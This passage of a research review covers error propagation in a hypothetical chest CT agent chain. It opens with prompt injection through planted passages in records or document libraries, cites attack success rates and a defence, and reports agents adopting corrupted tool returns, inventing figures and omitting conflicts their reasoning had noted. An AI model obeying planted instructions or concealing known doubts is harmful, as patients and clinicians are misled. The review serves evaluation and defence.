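An attacker can also plant text where an agent will retrieve it, such as in a document library or a patient's record, which is known as prompt injection. The text may contain a hidden instruction that the controller follows as if it were part of its task, or it may resemble ordinary clinical advice. In the chest CT chain, it could lead the controller to dismiss a real nodule, recommend the wrong treatment or call a tool it doesn't need for the task.

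*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested medical systems in which several language models discuss a case. In one system running on Llama-3.3-70B, a single planted passage changed 60.9% of the correct answers to the answer the attacker wanted. With Qwen3.8-27B, the figure was 26.8%. Discussion did not reliably protect the systems, because every model received the same planted text.

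One defence separates observations, such as symptoms and test results, from interpretations, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If an interpretation supports the system's answer, a model checks every interpretation against the observations alone. The software removes the interpretations that fail, and the system answers again. This reduced successful attacks to 7.4% with Llama and 3.7% with Qwen.

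The defence was less effective when the planted text was in retrieved documents, where harmful answers from the Qwen system fell from 26.5% to 14.1%. Attackers who could rewrite their text after each answer still succeeded in 27 to 35% of cases. The defence also treats the observations as true, so a nodule that a detector reported falsely could count as support for a wrong recommendation.

### What the remedies can catch

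An agent can reduce the risk of a wrong query by searching with the findings before it settles on a diagnosis. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026), a model first lists the symptoms, test results and timeline of a written case. Later steps can use the literature for context, but the decision must be based on this list. In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that questions simulated patients. The agent was more accurate when it began using its candidate diagnoses to choose questions at the tenth turn rather than the second, with a difference in accuracy of 18.1%.

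In the chest CT chain, even the basic finding comes from a tool. If the detector has run on both the original and denoised scans, though, the controller could search for "8 mm round spot visible only after denoising" instead of "solid lung nodule", which might retrieve passages about artefacts. But more detailed queries may also retrieve less relevant text. In Kim and colleagues' test, 15% of the passages retrieved for exam-style cases, which include long histories, were relevant, compared with 28% for patients' questions.

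Kim and colleagues improved retrieval by filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the query. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points over the same model without retrieval. But the rewritten query was the model's own first answer, so if that answer is wrong, the second search may look for the wrong condition.

A second remedy is to search for evidence against the diagnosis. Xiao and Yu tested this by adding an instruction to do so in the runs with a wrong suggestion. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

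| Model | Effect of the wrong suggestion | Effect of adding the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

The instruction led MiniMax to open the opposing evidence more often, but its accuracy fell further. The benefit elsewhere fits an earlier result in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), where eleven models had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Instructions that discouraged them from testing only confirming examples raised their average success from 42% to 56%. A hospital would need to test such an instruction with its own controller.

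For the false nodule, the agent also has to go beyond documents and check the original scan to find out whether the spot is a nodule. In Xiao and Yu's test, the collection contained the correct answer. A guideline library can help the controller identify what else looks like a nodule, but it contains no evidence about this particular patient.

Testing whether each citation supports its claim addresses the last failure in the list. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. An ordinary link often shows only that the source exists. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for validating each claim in a long answer separately. Such a test can catch an invented reference or a follow-up interval that the cited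 passage does not contain.

It would still pass the recommendation for the false nodule, because the guideline supports it. Given how physicians responded to CORA's citations, marking that sentence as "supported" could make the report more convincing. Developers could reduce this risk by linking statements about the patient to tool outputs and images, and statements about medicine to documents. The radiologist could then see that the guidelines support only the follow-up advice, and that the only evidence for the nodule is one detector's output on a denoised scan.

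## Why agents accept wrong tool returns

The controller receives the false nodule before the radiologist does and could check it then. Whether it does depends largely on how the tool fails. If the nodule detector crashes, it returns an error message, and most controllers try again or report the problem. If it returns "solid nodule, 8 mm" for a stretch of blood vessel, the result looks like a correct one. Most of the evidence on how agents handle such results comes from general agents that search the web, query databases or run code, not from medical imaging.

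### Silent failures in working tools

Silent failures are common in real scientific software. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 databases and analysis tools in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to research software. A language model compared each tool's documentation with its interfaces and proposed possible failures. An agent then ran test queries, and two members of the team repeated the tests by hand, confirming 91 failures in 198 test cases. The paper's definition of a silent failure also covers incomplete or ambiguous returns, if nothing alerts the agent or the user to the problem.

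Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in a tool's API, the interface other programs use to access it, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely each peptide is to work against microbes, but the API omits these probabilities. In a few cases, the return was complete and the agent misread it. One tool reports a score of −10 · log₁₀(Q), where Q measures statistical significance, so a Q of 0.05 gives 13 and a Q of 0.001 gives 30. The agent treated this score as a general measure of confidence. A controller could misread a nodule detector's score in the same way.

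The agent usually told the user about explicit errors, such as a failed login, but often didn't mention that a result might be truncated. Singh and colleagues warn that their proportions depend on which failures the language model proposed, so 91 out of 198 does not estimate how often tools fail.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent 15 public research APIs queries with plausible mistakes in filter names. Ten APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned a success status code with the count for the whole database, which was up to 691 times too large.

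### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much an error message matters. It tested six models (an ordinary and a reasoning version each of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen) on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a travel booking service and a file system. In each faulty run, a tool failed once. It timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. A language model that was not told whether there had been a fault then read the call, the result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

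In the 1,694 usable trials out of 1,920, agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time and a plausible wrong value 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong. If they would have raised false alarms at the same rate in the runs with wrong values, the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the remaining runs. The judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample, so small differences mean little, but the gap between explicit errors and plausible wrong values is large.

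The three explicit errors called for different responses, yet agents detected them at almost the same rate. An agent can recognise an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to recognise a wrong value it needs some expectation of what the value should be, for example that a car can't hold more fuel than its tank's capacity.

After a tool returned a wrong value, the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. But this measure covers only what the agent changed in the environment, so it would miss errors in what the agent told the user, which is the chest CT chain's only output.

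Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, isolated the effect of what a tool returns by having it give either misleading partial data or an explicit message that the data was unavailable, at the same point in the same task. Four agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 35.2% of the runs with partial data and 16.0% of the runs with the message. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once.

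### How often a wrong return reaches the answer

An agent can report a problem and still use the wrong value, so Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured what ended up in the final answer. They tested 14 models with three tools and corrupted the returns in a different way for each:

- **Web search.** For 418 factual questions, a language model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
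- **Sub-agent.** The agent asked a second language model to summarise papers and novels. Each summary contained one false headline claim, for example that the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, relies on convolution instead of attention.
- **Code executor.** For 300 arithmetic problems, the software replaced every number o in the output with s · o · r or s · o / r. The factor r lay between 1.01 and 2, and s was +1 or −1, so half the results had the wrong sign.

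The adoption rate is how often an agent carries a corrupted return into its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the same model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
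| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents sometimes accepted even absurd returns. When the search results gave an answer to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. When the code output was wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, they adopted it 24.5% of the time.

Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger ones: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Although the samples were small, none of the four came close to resisting the corrupted results. Their adoption rates ranged from 48.9 to 59.3% and their override rates from 33.3 to 40.0%. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6 to 54.5%.

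Agents mainly rejected the errors that were easy to check. In the arithmetic test, they adopted 56.3% of the wrong results that had the correct sign but only 14.7% of those that had the wrong sign. They adopted 13.0% of the wrong sums and 57.1% of the wrong logarithms. A nodule detector's output offers few such clues, since a score of 0.86 looks as plausible as a score of 0.43.

A wrong value can also be more persuasive because it comes from a tool. When six of the models received the same wrong number from the user instead of the code executor, the adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. Part of this difference may be because the models were following instructions, since the prompt had told them to use the executor. Wrong search results were about as persuasive from the user as from the tool.

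### When the reasoning contains the right answer

In many of these runs, the agent had already worked out the correct answer. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B adopted a wrong code result in 355 runs. Its written reasoning contained a mention of a conflict in 312 of them and the correct value in 259, but none of the final answers warned the user. The thinking version of the larger Qwen3-235B adopted a wrong result in 173 runs, stated the correct value in 111 of them and warned the user in 12. Some conflicts concerned only rounding or formatting, so mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence that the agent had worked out the answer.

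It is unclear how far this extends to other models, because the GPT and Gemini models provided only summaries of their reasoning. The lack of warnings was more widespread. Across the search and code tests, 4.2% of answers containing a corrupted value included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in about half of such search answers, the figure was 1.5%.

Experiments by Dip and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes accept a wrong return because the prompt does not let them decline to answer. Seven open models had to count the records in a catalogue that matched certain conditions, using a service with silent faults, such as ignoring one of the conditions. They gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs, and still did so in 70.1% when the harness ran a consistency check and told the model that the result had failed it. The error rate dropped to 18.2% when the prompt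 also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", although rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 59%. When the prompt allowed that answer but the model was not told the result of the check, 73.3% of the answers were wrong.

The models therefore needed evidence of an error and an acceptable alternative to giving a number. This doesn't explain the arithmetic runs, in which Qwen could have reported the value it had calculated itself.

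### Deferring to a trained model

Unlike a search engine or code executor, an expert model has learned from data and is often wrong. The closest test of an agent using such a model is *When the Tool Decides* by Wang and Vemuri (2026). They trained a graph neural network, a model that classifies items using both their content and their links, to assign papers in a citation network to one of 40 subjects. They then froze it and offered it as a tool to an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, which also received each paper's title and abstract.

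The agent could request the network's predicted subject and confidence, a separate warning score indicating that the prediction was likely to be wrong, and the probabilities of links to other papers. In 83% of cases, it made exactly one call, took the predicted subject and never requested the warning score. Its answers matched the network's 97.6 to 99.2% of the time, but matched the answers it gave without tools only 17 to 37% of the time. The prompt told the agent to call tools before answering, so the experiment tests how it used the results, not whether it would choose to call the tools.

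Wang and Vemuri also gave the same model a different tool, which looked up the known subjects of linked papers. They grouped the results by how many linked papers shared the paper's subject.

| Linked papers with the same subject | Agent with the network | Network alone | Agent with the lookup | Agent without tools | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
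| 30 to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

The last column is 12 to 22 percentage points higher than the agent with the network. This gap overstates how much the agent loses by deferring, although Wang and Vemuri interpret it as that loss. The agent did not have the lookup tool, so it did not ignore that option. The last column is also an oracle score, and selection rules based on signals such as the network's confidence recovered only between a sixth and a third of the gap.

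The near-total agreement with the tool was partly specific to Qwen. With the same network and an English prompt, Mistral-7B agreed with the tool 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%, compared with 98% for Qwen. On a second network, of Wikipedia articles, Qwen again agreed in 96 to 100% of cases.

### Whether larger and reasoning models resist better

The studies seem to conflict on how a model's size affects whether it accepts what a tool returns. In the graph test, agreement with the tool rose from 60% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. In the tests with corrupted returns, larger models usually did better. Gemma-4-31B adopted 22.5% of the sub-agent's false claims, compared with 61.4% for Gemma-4-12B. However, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse than GPT-OSS-20B with the code executor.

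The choice of measure explains much of this conflict. Adoption counts only wrong returns, while agreement also counts correct ones, so a model that uses a tool badly can have low agreement and appear sceptical. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent was 12 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the network it disagreed with. The graph test also used models of at most 7 billion parameters, which are smaller than the Gemma and GPT-OSS models.

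Larger models may do little better when a tool's return contains no clue that it is wrong. Three larger commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong counts in 70.2% of Dip and colleagues' faulty runs, almost as often as the seven open models. The kind of fault can matter more than the choice of model. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, the kind of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in invented answers, while the choice of model explained 3.8%.

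The results on reasoning also seem to conflict. Kraishan found that reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. They changed their next action more often, but recovered no more often. Yet Yang and colleagues found that thinking lowered the adoption rate for both sizes of Qwen3 with all three tools. For Qwen3-235B, the rate fell from 75.7 to 57.7% in search and from 37.9 to 19.2% with the code executor. Similarly, Kaynar and colleagues found that removing written reasoning from their agents raised the share of runs with an invented answer from 17.3 to 25.6%.

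Two differences between the studies could account for this. Kraishan's figure combines all four faults, three of which produced an explicit error, so it doesn't measure resistance to silent failures. It also depends on what the agent wrote after the call, so an agent that detected a problem but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. The Qwen traces contain many such cases. Reasoning seems to reduce the number of wrong values that reach the answer, but developers can't rely on the agent to report the values it doubts.

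### Whether an instruction to verify helps

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to check its tools. According to Kraishan's account of *Tools Fail* (2024), language models often accepted the output of a deliberately faulty calculator, but a short disclaimer helped them detect the errors. Later tests on longer tasks gave mixed results.

| Study | Instruction | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
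| Kraishan | Check whether each result is as expected | Wrong values reported as a problem | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Dip and colleagues | Inspect each result with a checklist | Wrong answers | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report missing data and never invent a value | Invented answers, all faults | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The same | Invented answers, truncated data | 38% | 40% |
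| Yang and colleagues | Verify returns that conflict with prior knowledge | Adoption, search | 75.4% | 70.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same | Adoption, sub-agent | 39.0% | 35.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same | Adoption, code executor | 40.2% | 30.4% |

The task explains part of the pattern, because an instruction can help only if the agent has some other way to find the error. The effect was largest in the arithmetic test, where the agent could do the sum itself. In the catalogue test, the service returned only a count, so rereading it revealed nothing. Similarly, when data is truncated, the rows that arrive are genuine, so an instruction not to invent values does not stop an agent from treating a partial table as complete.

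This explanation fits Kraishan's result less well, because the fault occurred only once and a repeated call would have returned the correct value. But the instruction asked for a brief check, not another call, and Kraishan tested that instruction on only one pair of Claude models. The study measured whether agents reported the problem, not whether they used the wrong value.

The effect of the instruction to verify also depends on the model. With the sub-agent, it lowered adoption by 18.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and 14.9 for Muse Glimmer, but did not clearly lower it for the other four models. Telling agents instead to compare each return with prior knowledge reduced average adoption in search further, to 67.6%. It also lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%, almost entirely because Qwen3-30B began to reject correct results.

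Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested whether telling an agent to verify its first answer works better than having it start again. Their agents analysed small tables through a tool whose returns contained errors, such as the highest revenue attached to the wrong store, while the tables stayed correct. In one experiment, the tool corrupted only the first relevant return. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of 118 tasks in a single attempt and 100% when it started again and the software kept the second answer. When the second attempt received the first answer with an instruction to verify it, the score was 90%. Automatic scoring probably understated the 90%, since human graders gave both methods 100% on a sample of 20 tasks, but the instruction still showed no advantage over starting again.

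The second attempt worked because the tool now returned correct data. In a separate test with public tables, the model recovered in 48 of 48 plain retries and 47 of 48 reviews when the new evidence was correct. It never recovered when the new evidence was corrupted. When the tool could also corrupt later returns, Tao and Yin found that the agent checked and still adopted the wrong answer in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had returned corrupted data. Rerunning the nodule detector on the same denoised scan has the same problem, because a deterministic detector will return the same nodule. Running it on the original scan at least gives the agent different evidence.

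A tool could also include a reliability rating with its results. Labelling every corrupted search result as "low" reliability, and telling the models to consider the label, reduced average adoption only from 75.4% to 70.3%. Yang and colleagues also trained models to prefer answers that resist false results. This reduced adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, for Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points.

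### When deferring is the right choice

An agent that accepts tool returns is not necessarily making a mistake. Developers add tools because they are usually better than the language model at the task. Suppose a tool is right with probability t and the model alone with probability p, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the tool is

t(1 − p) / [t(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

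Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, it is the tool about 95% of the time. A model with only these two averages to go on should therefore defer whenever they disagree, even though it is good at the task itself. Not deferring risks lower accuracy. In the graph test, Mistral and OLMo followed the network less often than Qwen did, and they got 32% and 36% of the papers right, while the network alone got 49%.

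The override rate best answers this objection because it excludes questions for which the model had no better answer of its own. In the arithmetic test, the override rate was 33.5%, almost the same as the adoption rate of 35.5%, so ignorance explains very little of the adoption there. In the search test, the override rate was 56.4%, compared with an adoption rate of 68.0%, which suggests that the models relied on the tool somewhat more when they didn't know the answer.

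The measure has two weaknesses. First, a model doesn't know in advance which of its answers are right, so deferring to a usually reliable tool can be sensible even on questions it would have answered correctly. Adopting a result with the wrong sign, or withholding a conflicting value the model has already calculated, is harder to defend. Second, lucky guesses can count as knowledge. In one test, agents answered four-option questions about long documents they had not received, relying on a sub-agent's report. When one decisive sentence in the report was false, the override rate was 91.9%. But a model guessing independently at random would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of such questions.

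This second weakness matters for the chest CT chain, because a controller that can't read the scan could only guess whether it contains a nodule. There would then be almost no valid cases for measuring the override rate. A developer could instead test the controller with false returns that contradict information it has, such as a nodule whose coordinates lie outside the outline of the lungs. If the controller still reports the nodule without comment, the tool's usual accuracy doesn't justify accepting the return.

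## How errors combine along the chain

To estimate how often the chest CT chain produces a wrong report, a hospital has to combine the error rates of all the chain's steps. The combined rate depends on whether later steps correct earlier mistakes or build on them.

### The product rule

Suppose that step i of a chain is correct with probability pᵢ when its input is correct, that the steps fail independently and that any error spoils the final result. The chance of a correct result is then

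P(correct) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

The product of the steps' reliabilities shrinks quickly in long chains. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 100 steps with 99% reliability each give a correct result only 36.6% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives from the same rule that a model's chance of success falls to s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the reliability of each step. At 99% reliability, the chance falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693.

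The chest CT chain is much shorter. Suppose it has five steps with these invented success rates: 0.96 for denoising, 0.97 for outlining the lungs so that the detector searches only there, 0.90 for detecting nodules, 0.92 for retrieval and 0.97 for reporting. Their product is 0.748, so about a quarter of the reports would be wrong even though no step fails more than one time in ten.

### Adding repair to the model

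The product rule treats every error as permanent, but a later step can sometimes correct an earlier one. Let c be the probability that the result so far is wrong, e the chance that the next step adds an error to a correct result, and r the chance that it repairs an inherited error. After that step,

c(new) = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)e

The first term covers inherited errors that remain, and the second covers new errors. The table uses the same invented success rates and an invented repair rate of r = 0.3 from the second step on.

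| Step | Success rate | Inherited errors that remain | New errors | Correct so far, r = 0.3 | Correct so far, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 96% | none | 4.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Outlining the lungs | 97% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| Detecting nodules | 90% | 4.0% | 9.4% | 86.6% | 83.8% |
| Retrieval | 92% | 9.4% | 6.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% |
| Reporting | 97% | 11.4% | 2.5% | 86.1% | 74.8% |

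With repair, 86.1% of results are correct at the end of the chain. The share rises at the last step because reporting repairs more errors than it adds.

If r = 0, no later step repairs an error, and the equation becomes 1 − c(new) = (1 − c)(1 − e), which is the product rule again. This is realistic for some errors. If the denoiser erases a nodule and every later step works only from the denoised scan, none of them can restore it.

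In a long chain with constant e and r, the share of wrong results approaches e / (e + r). With e = 5% and r = 30%, it levels off at 14.3%. Without repair, almost every result eventually becomes wrong.

The two models also imply different priorities for which step to improve. Under the product rule, the position of a step doesn't matter. In the repair model, eliminating all the denoiser's errors raises the final share of correct results only from 86.1% to 86.7%. Eliminating the smaller number of reporting errors raises it to 88.6%, because no step follows the report to repair its mistakes.

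### How often agents repair their errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors made by agents operating desktop programs or websites. The agents repaired 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks without outside help. In desktop tasks, the rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, repaired only 18.74% of its wrong steps in tasks with several rounds of tool use.

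These figures count a repair at any later point in the run, so they are not directly comparable with r, which is a rate per step. An r of 0.3, for example, would repair 76% of errors within four steps. The repair rate also doesn't seem to be constant. The median repair on the desktop took two steps, yet the agents never repaired 45% of the errors. Some errors are apparently easy to repair and others almost impossible, so a single average for r can be misleading.

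Agents probably catch silent failures less often in a medical chain than when they operate a computer interface. An agent that types into the wrong field can often see the mistake on the next screen, but a false nodule looks like a real one. Agents also adopt corrupted tool returns at high rates, which supports this estimate.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 95 failed runs of general multi-agent systems, annotated with Claude. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. When they did respond to a problem, they never fully removed the error. They typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. This doesn't show that r is close to zero in general, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent repaired its error and succeeded.

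Wang and colleagues also add a third state to the repair model, for failures that nobody can undo. In their illustration, each step has a 3% chance of adding an error, and an existing error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. About 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps without repair, rising to about 60% when the repair rate is 25%. In a hospital, an error might become irreversible when a doctor acts on the report.

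### What both models leave out

Errors can have a common cause. If the patient moves during the scan, the blur may cause errors in the denoiser, the lung model and the detector together. With the five invented success rates, the chance that every step is correct could range from 72%, if no two errors affect the same scan, to 90%, if all the other errors occur on scans that the detector also gets wrong. Shared causes can therefore make a chain more reliable than the product rule predicts.

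Errors in a shared input are harder to repair, because a step that receives the same faulty image may have no better information. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a skin-lesion agent, a fault in the shared photograph could make the retrieval tool and the language model wrong together. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree, so their agreement can look like confirmation.

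Some errors don't affect the outcome. For example, a denoiser might distort part of a lung that contains no nodule. In the desktop and web tasks, agents still completed 20.6% of the runs in which they had repaired none of their errors.

A chain can also reach the right answer by luck. If the denoiser erases a real nodule and the detector mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule, the report will correctly say that the patient has a nodule but give the wrong location. A developer who checks only whether the patient has a nodule will count this as a repair of the denoiser's error.

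*Show Me the Answer* (2026) tests a two-step chain in which one model crops the relevant part of a dashboard and another finds the target inside the crop. The first model was wrong in 38 of 414 cases, and the chain was still right in 14 of those, an apparent repair rate of 36.8%. But some of these errors may not have needed repair, because the second model can often work with an imperfect crop. The models' separate scores also don't determine how well the chain works. Both models failed their separate tests in two cases where the chain was still right, and the chain failed in another 15 cases where both had passed, partly because a crop can pass its test without containing the whole target.

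Finally, earlier errors can make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first addition, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

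The team then replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. They scored only the new addition, so an inherited wrong total did not count against the model. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show this effect, so the problem may matter less for current controllers that reason before each step.

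*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates the effect by multiplying the error rate by 1 + k at every step, where k measures the influence of earlier errors. If k were 0.1, a made-up value, an error rate of 3% at the first step would rise to 4.4% by the fifth. The paper does not fit the formula to data, so it is only an illustration.

### When an error becomes a derived fact

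A wrong number can become harder to recognise as later steps use it. Suppose a nodule has measured 6 mm for a year, but the agent's measuring tool now wrongly returns 8 mm. A script calculates that the volume has more than doubled, since (8/6)³ ≈ 2.4, and the final report describes a fast-growing nodule. The conclusion follows from the measurement, and the report may not mention the 8 mm.

*MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent comparing scans over time converted rough on-screen boxes into coordinates. It then reported lesion diameters in millimetres and a change in size, without validated outlines to support those measurements.

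*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied this process in a chain of four language-model agents that wrote financial reports. The researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, the analyst calculated changes, the writer turned the results into prose and the reviewer checked the text for consistency. Each agent after the researcher received only the previous agent's text.

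Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures after the first step, typically changing an amount by 15 to 40%. After each step, they tested whether GPT-4o could detect the errors without the correct figures, and whether a script that had the correct figures could detect them. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they recorded how often the wrong figure was still in the text.

| After | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by the script | Wrong figure still present (separate run) |
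|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 92.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 60.7% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that each transformation makes the errors harder to detect. The last column suggests that part of the decline occurs simply because some wrong figures drop out of the text. The report may still be wrong, since a conclusion based on a dropped figure may remain.

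In their state-transition model, an error moves from a raw fact to a derived figure, then to narrative, and finally becomes invisible. The probabilities that it escapes detection at these three boundaries are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying these probabilities gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, but the measured rate was 16.2%.

These probabilities are the miss rates of three automatic checks that Singh and Pawar added between the agents, so they don't describe how errors spread in an unchecked chain. The checks also did not fail independently, which is an example of the common-cause problem. Together they missed 23.1% of the errors, although some of these later disappeared from the text. Independent checks with the same miss rates would have missed 10.6%. The first check alone missed 24.6%, so the other two, which used the same method, added almost nothing.

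Singh and Pawar also argue that early checks work better than late ones. With a check after every agent, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 60.7% with none. But the final check could only report errors, while the earlier ones could pass corrections to the next agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from checking early and how much from being able to correct errors. All the errors were planted numbers in financial texts, so the rates may be quite different in a medical chain.

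Medical image processing has a related problem even without a language model. In *Large-Scale Deployment and Analytical Implications of Structured Quality Control* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026), trained raters inspected the results of seven processing pipelines on 18,328 brain MRI scans. Some outputs looked acceptable although an earlier step had failed. For example, one map of connections between brain regions looked reasonable even though preprocessing had revealed faulty slices through the middle of the brain.

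How easily a preprocessing failure can be seen depends on the next tool. Software that traces nerve fibres often exposed these failures, while software that estimates the brain's age could hide them. Visual inspection can't show how much the earlier failure distorted the final measurement.

### Compounding as an explanation for poor results

It is difficult to prove that compounding errors are why an agent with many steps does worse than a simpler system, although they are an obvious explanation. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) compared three ways of using a language model to answer questions about program code. The model could write a database query directly, fill in a form from which ordinary software built the query, or work as an agent with five search tools and up to ten steps. The table shows how often each design gave the correct result on 20 tasks, with three runs per task.

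| Model | Direct query | Form | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

With the same model, the form-based design solved every task that the agent solved. The agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from a large set of partly relevant results, kept exploring without reaching an answer, or obtained the correct result and then misread it.

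Narasimhan writes that compounding fits the data but that the study did not isolate it. The agent on Qwen 72B took 4.8 steps on average. At 90% accuracy per step, the product rule would give about 60%, far more than the measured 25%. Reaching 25% would require about 75% accuracy per step, but Narasimhan did not measure per-step accuracy.

The designs differed in more than the number of steps. The form limited the model to a few valid options, and the form's software covered every task in the test. The agent had to write its final answer as text, which made automatic scoring less reliable. With Qwen 72B, more lenient scoring raised the agent's result to 35.0%, and 8 of its 60 runs reached the step limit without an answer.

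A medical example is similarly ambiguous. *MedScribe* reports lower F1 scores for CT reports on the 10% of scans with the largest measured lung volumes, where the software had probably drawn the lungs too large. The average over 18 findings was 0.234 on these scans, compared with 0.323 on all scans. For the ten lung findings, it was 0.230 compared with 0.312. The paper attributes the drop to errors that spread from the lung outlines through the measurements and the search for similar cases.

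But the averages imply that the score for the other eight findings fell by about 0.10, slightly more than for the lung findings. A bad lung outline could cause this by retrieving an unsuitable case for the whole report. The scans themselves might also be harder to interpret, since some diseases really do enlarge the lungs.

### An experiment that would isolate compounding

To separate compounding from these other explanations, a developer would have to control what each step inherits. For the chest CT chain, this requires test scans with known nodules. The developer would run the same scans through the same tools and controller under three conditions:

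- **Normal run.** Each step receives whatever the previous step produced.
- **Corrected input.** Before each step, the software replaces the inherited result with a correct one. The errors that the step then makes give its e.
- **Planted error.** The software gives the step a wrong result instead. The share that it corrects gives its r.

The developer could insert these values into the repair equation and compare the prediction with the normal runs. A close match would support compounding as the explanation, while a large difference would suggest that common causes, harmless errors or changes in the form of an error also matter. The planted errors should be mistakes that the denoiser and detector have made on other test scans, because artificial ones may be easier to repair.

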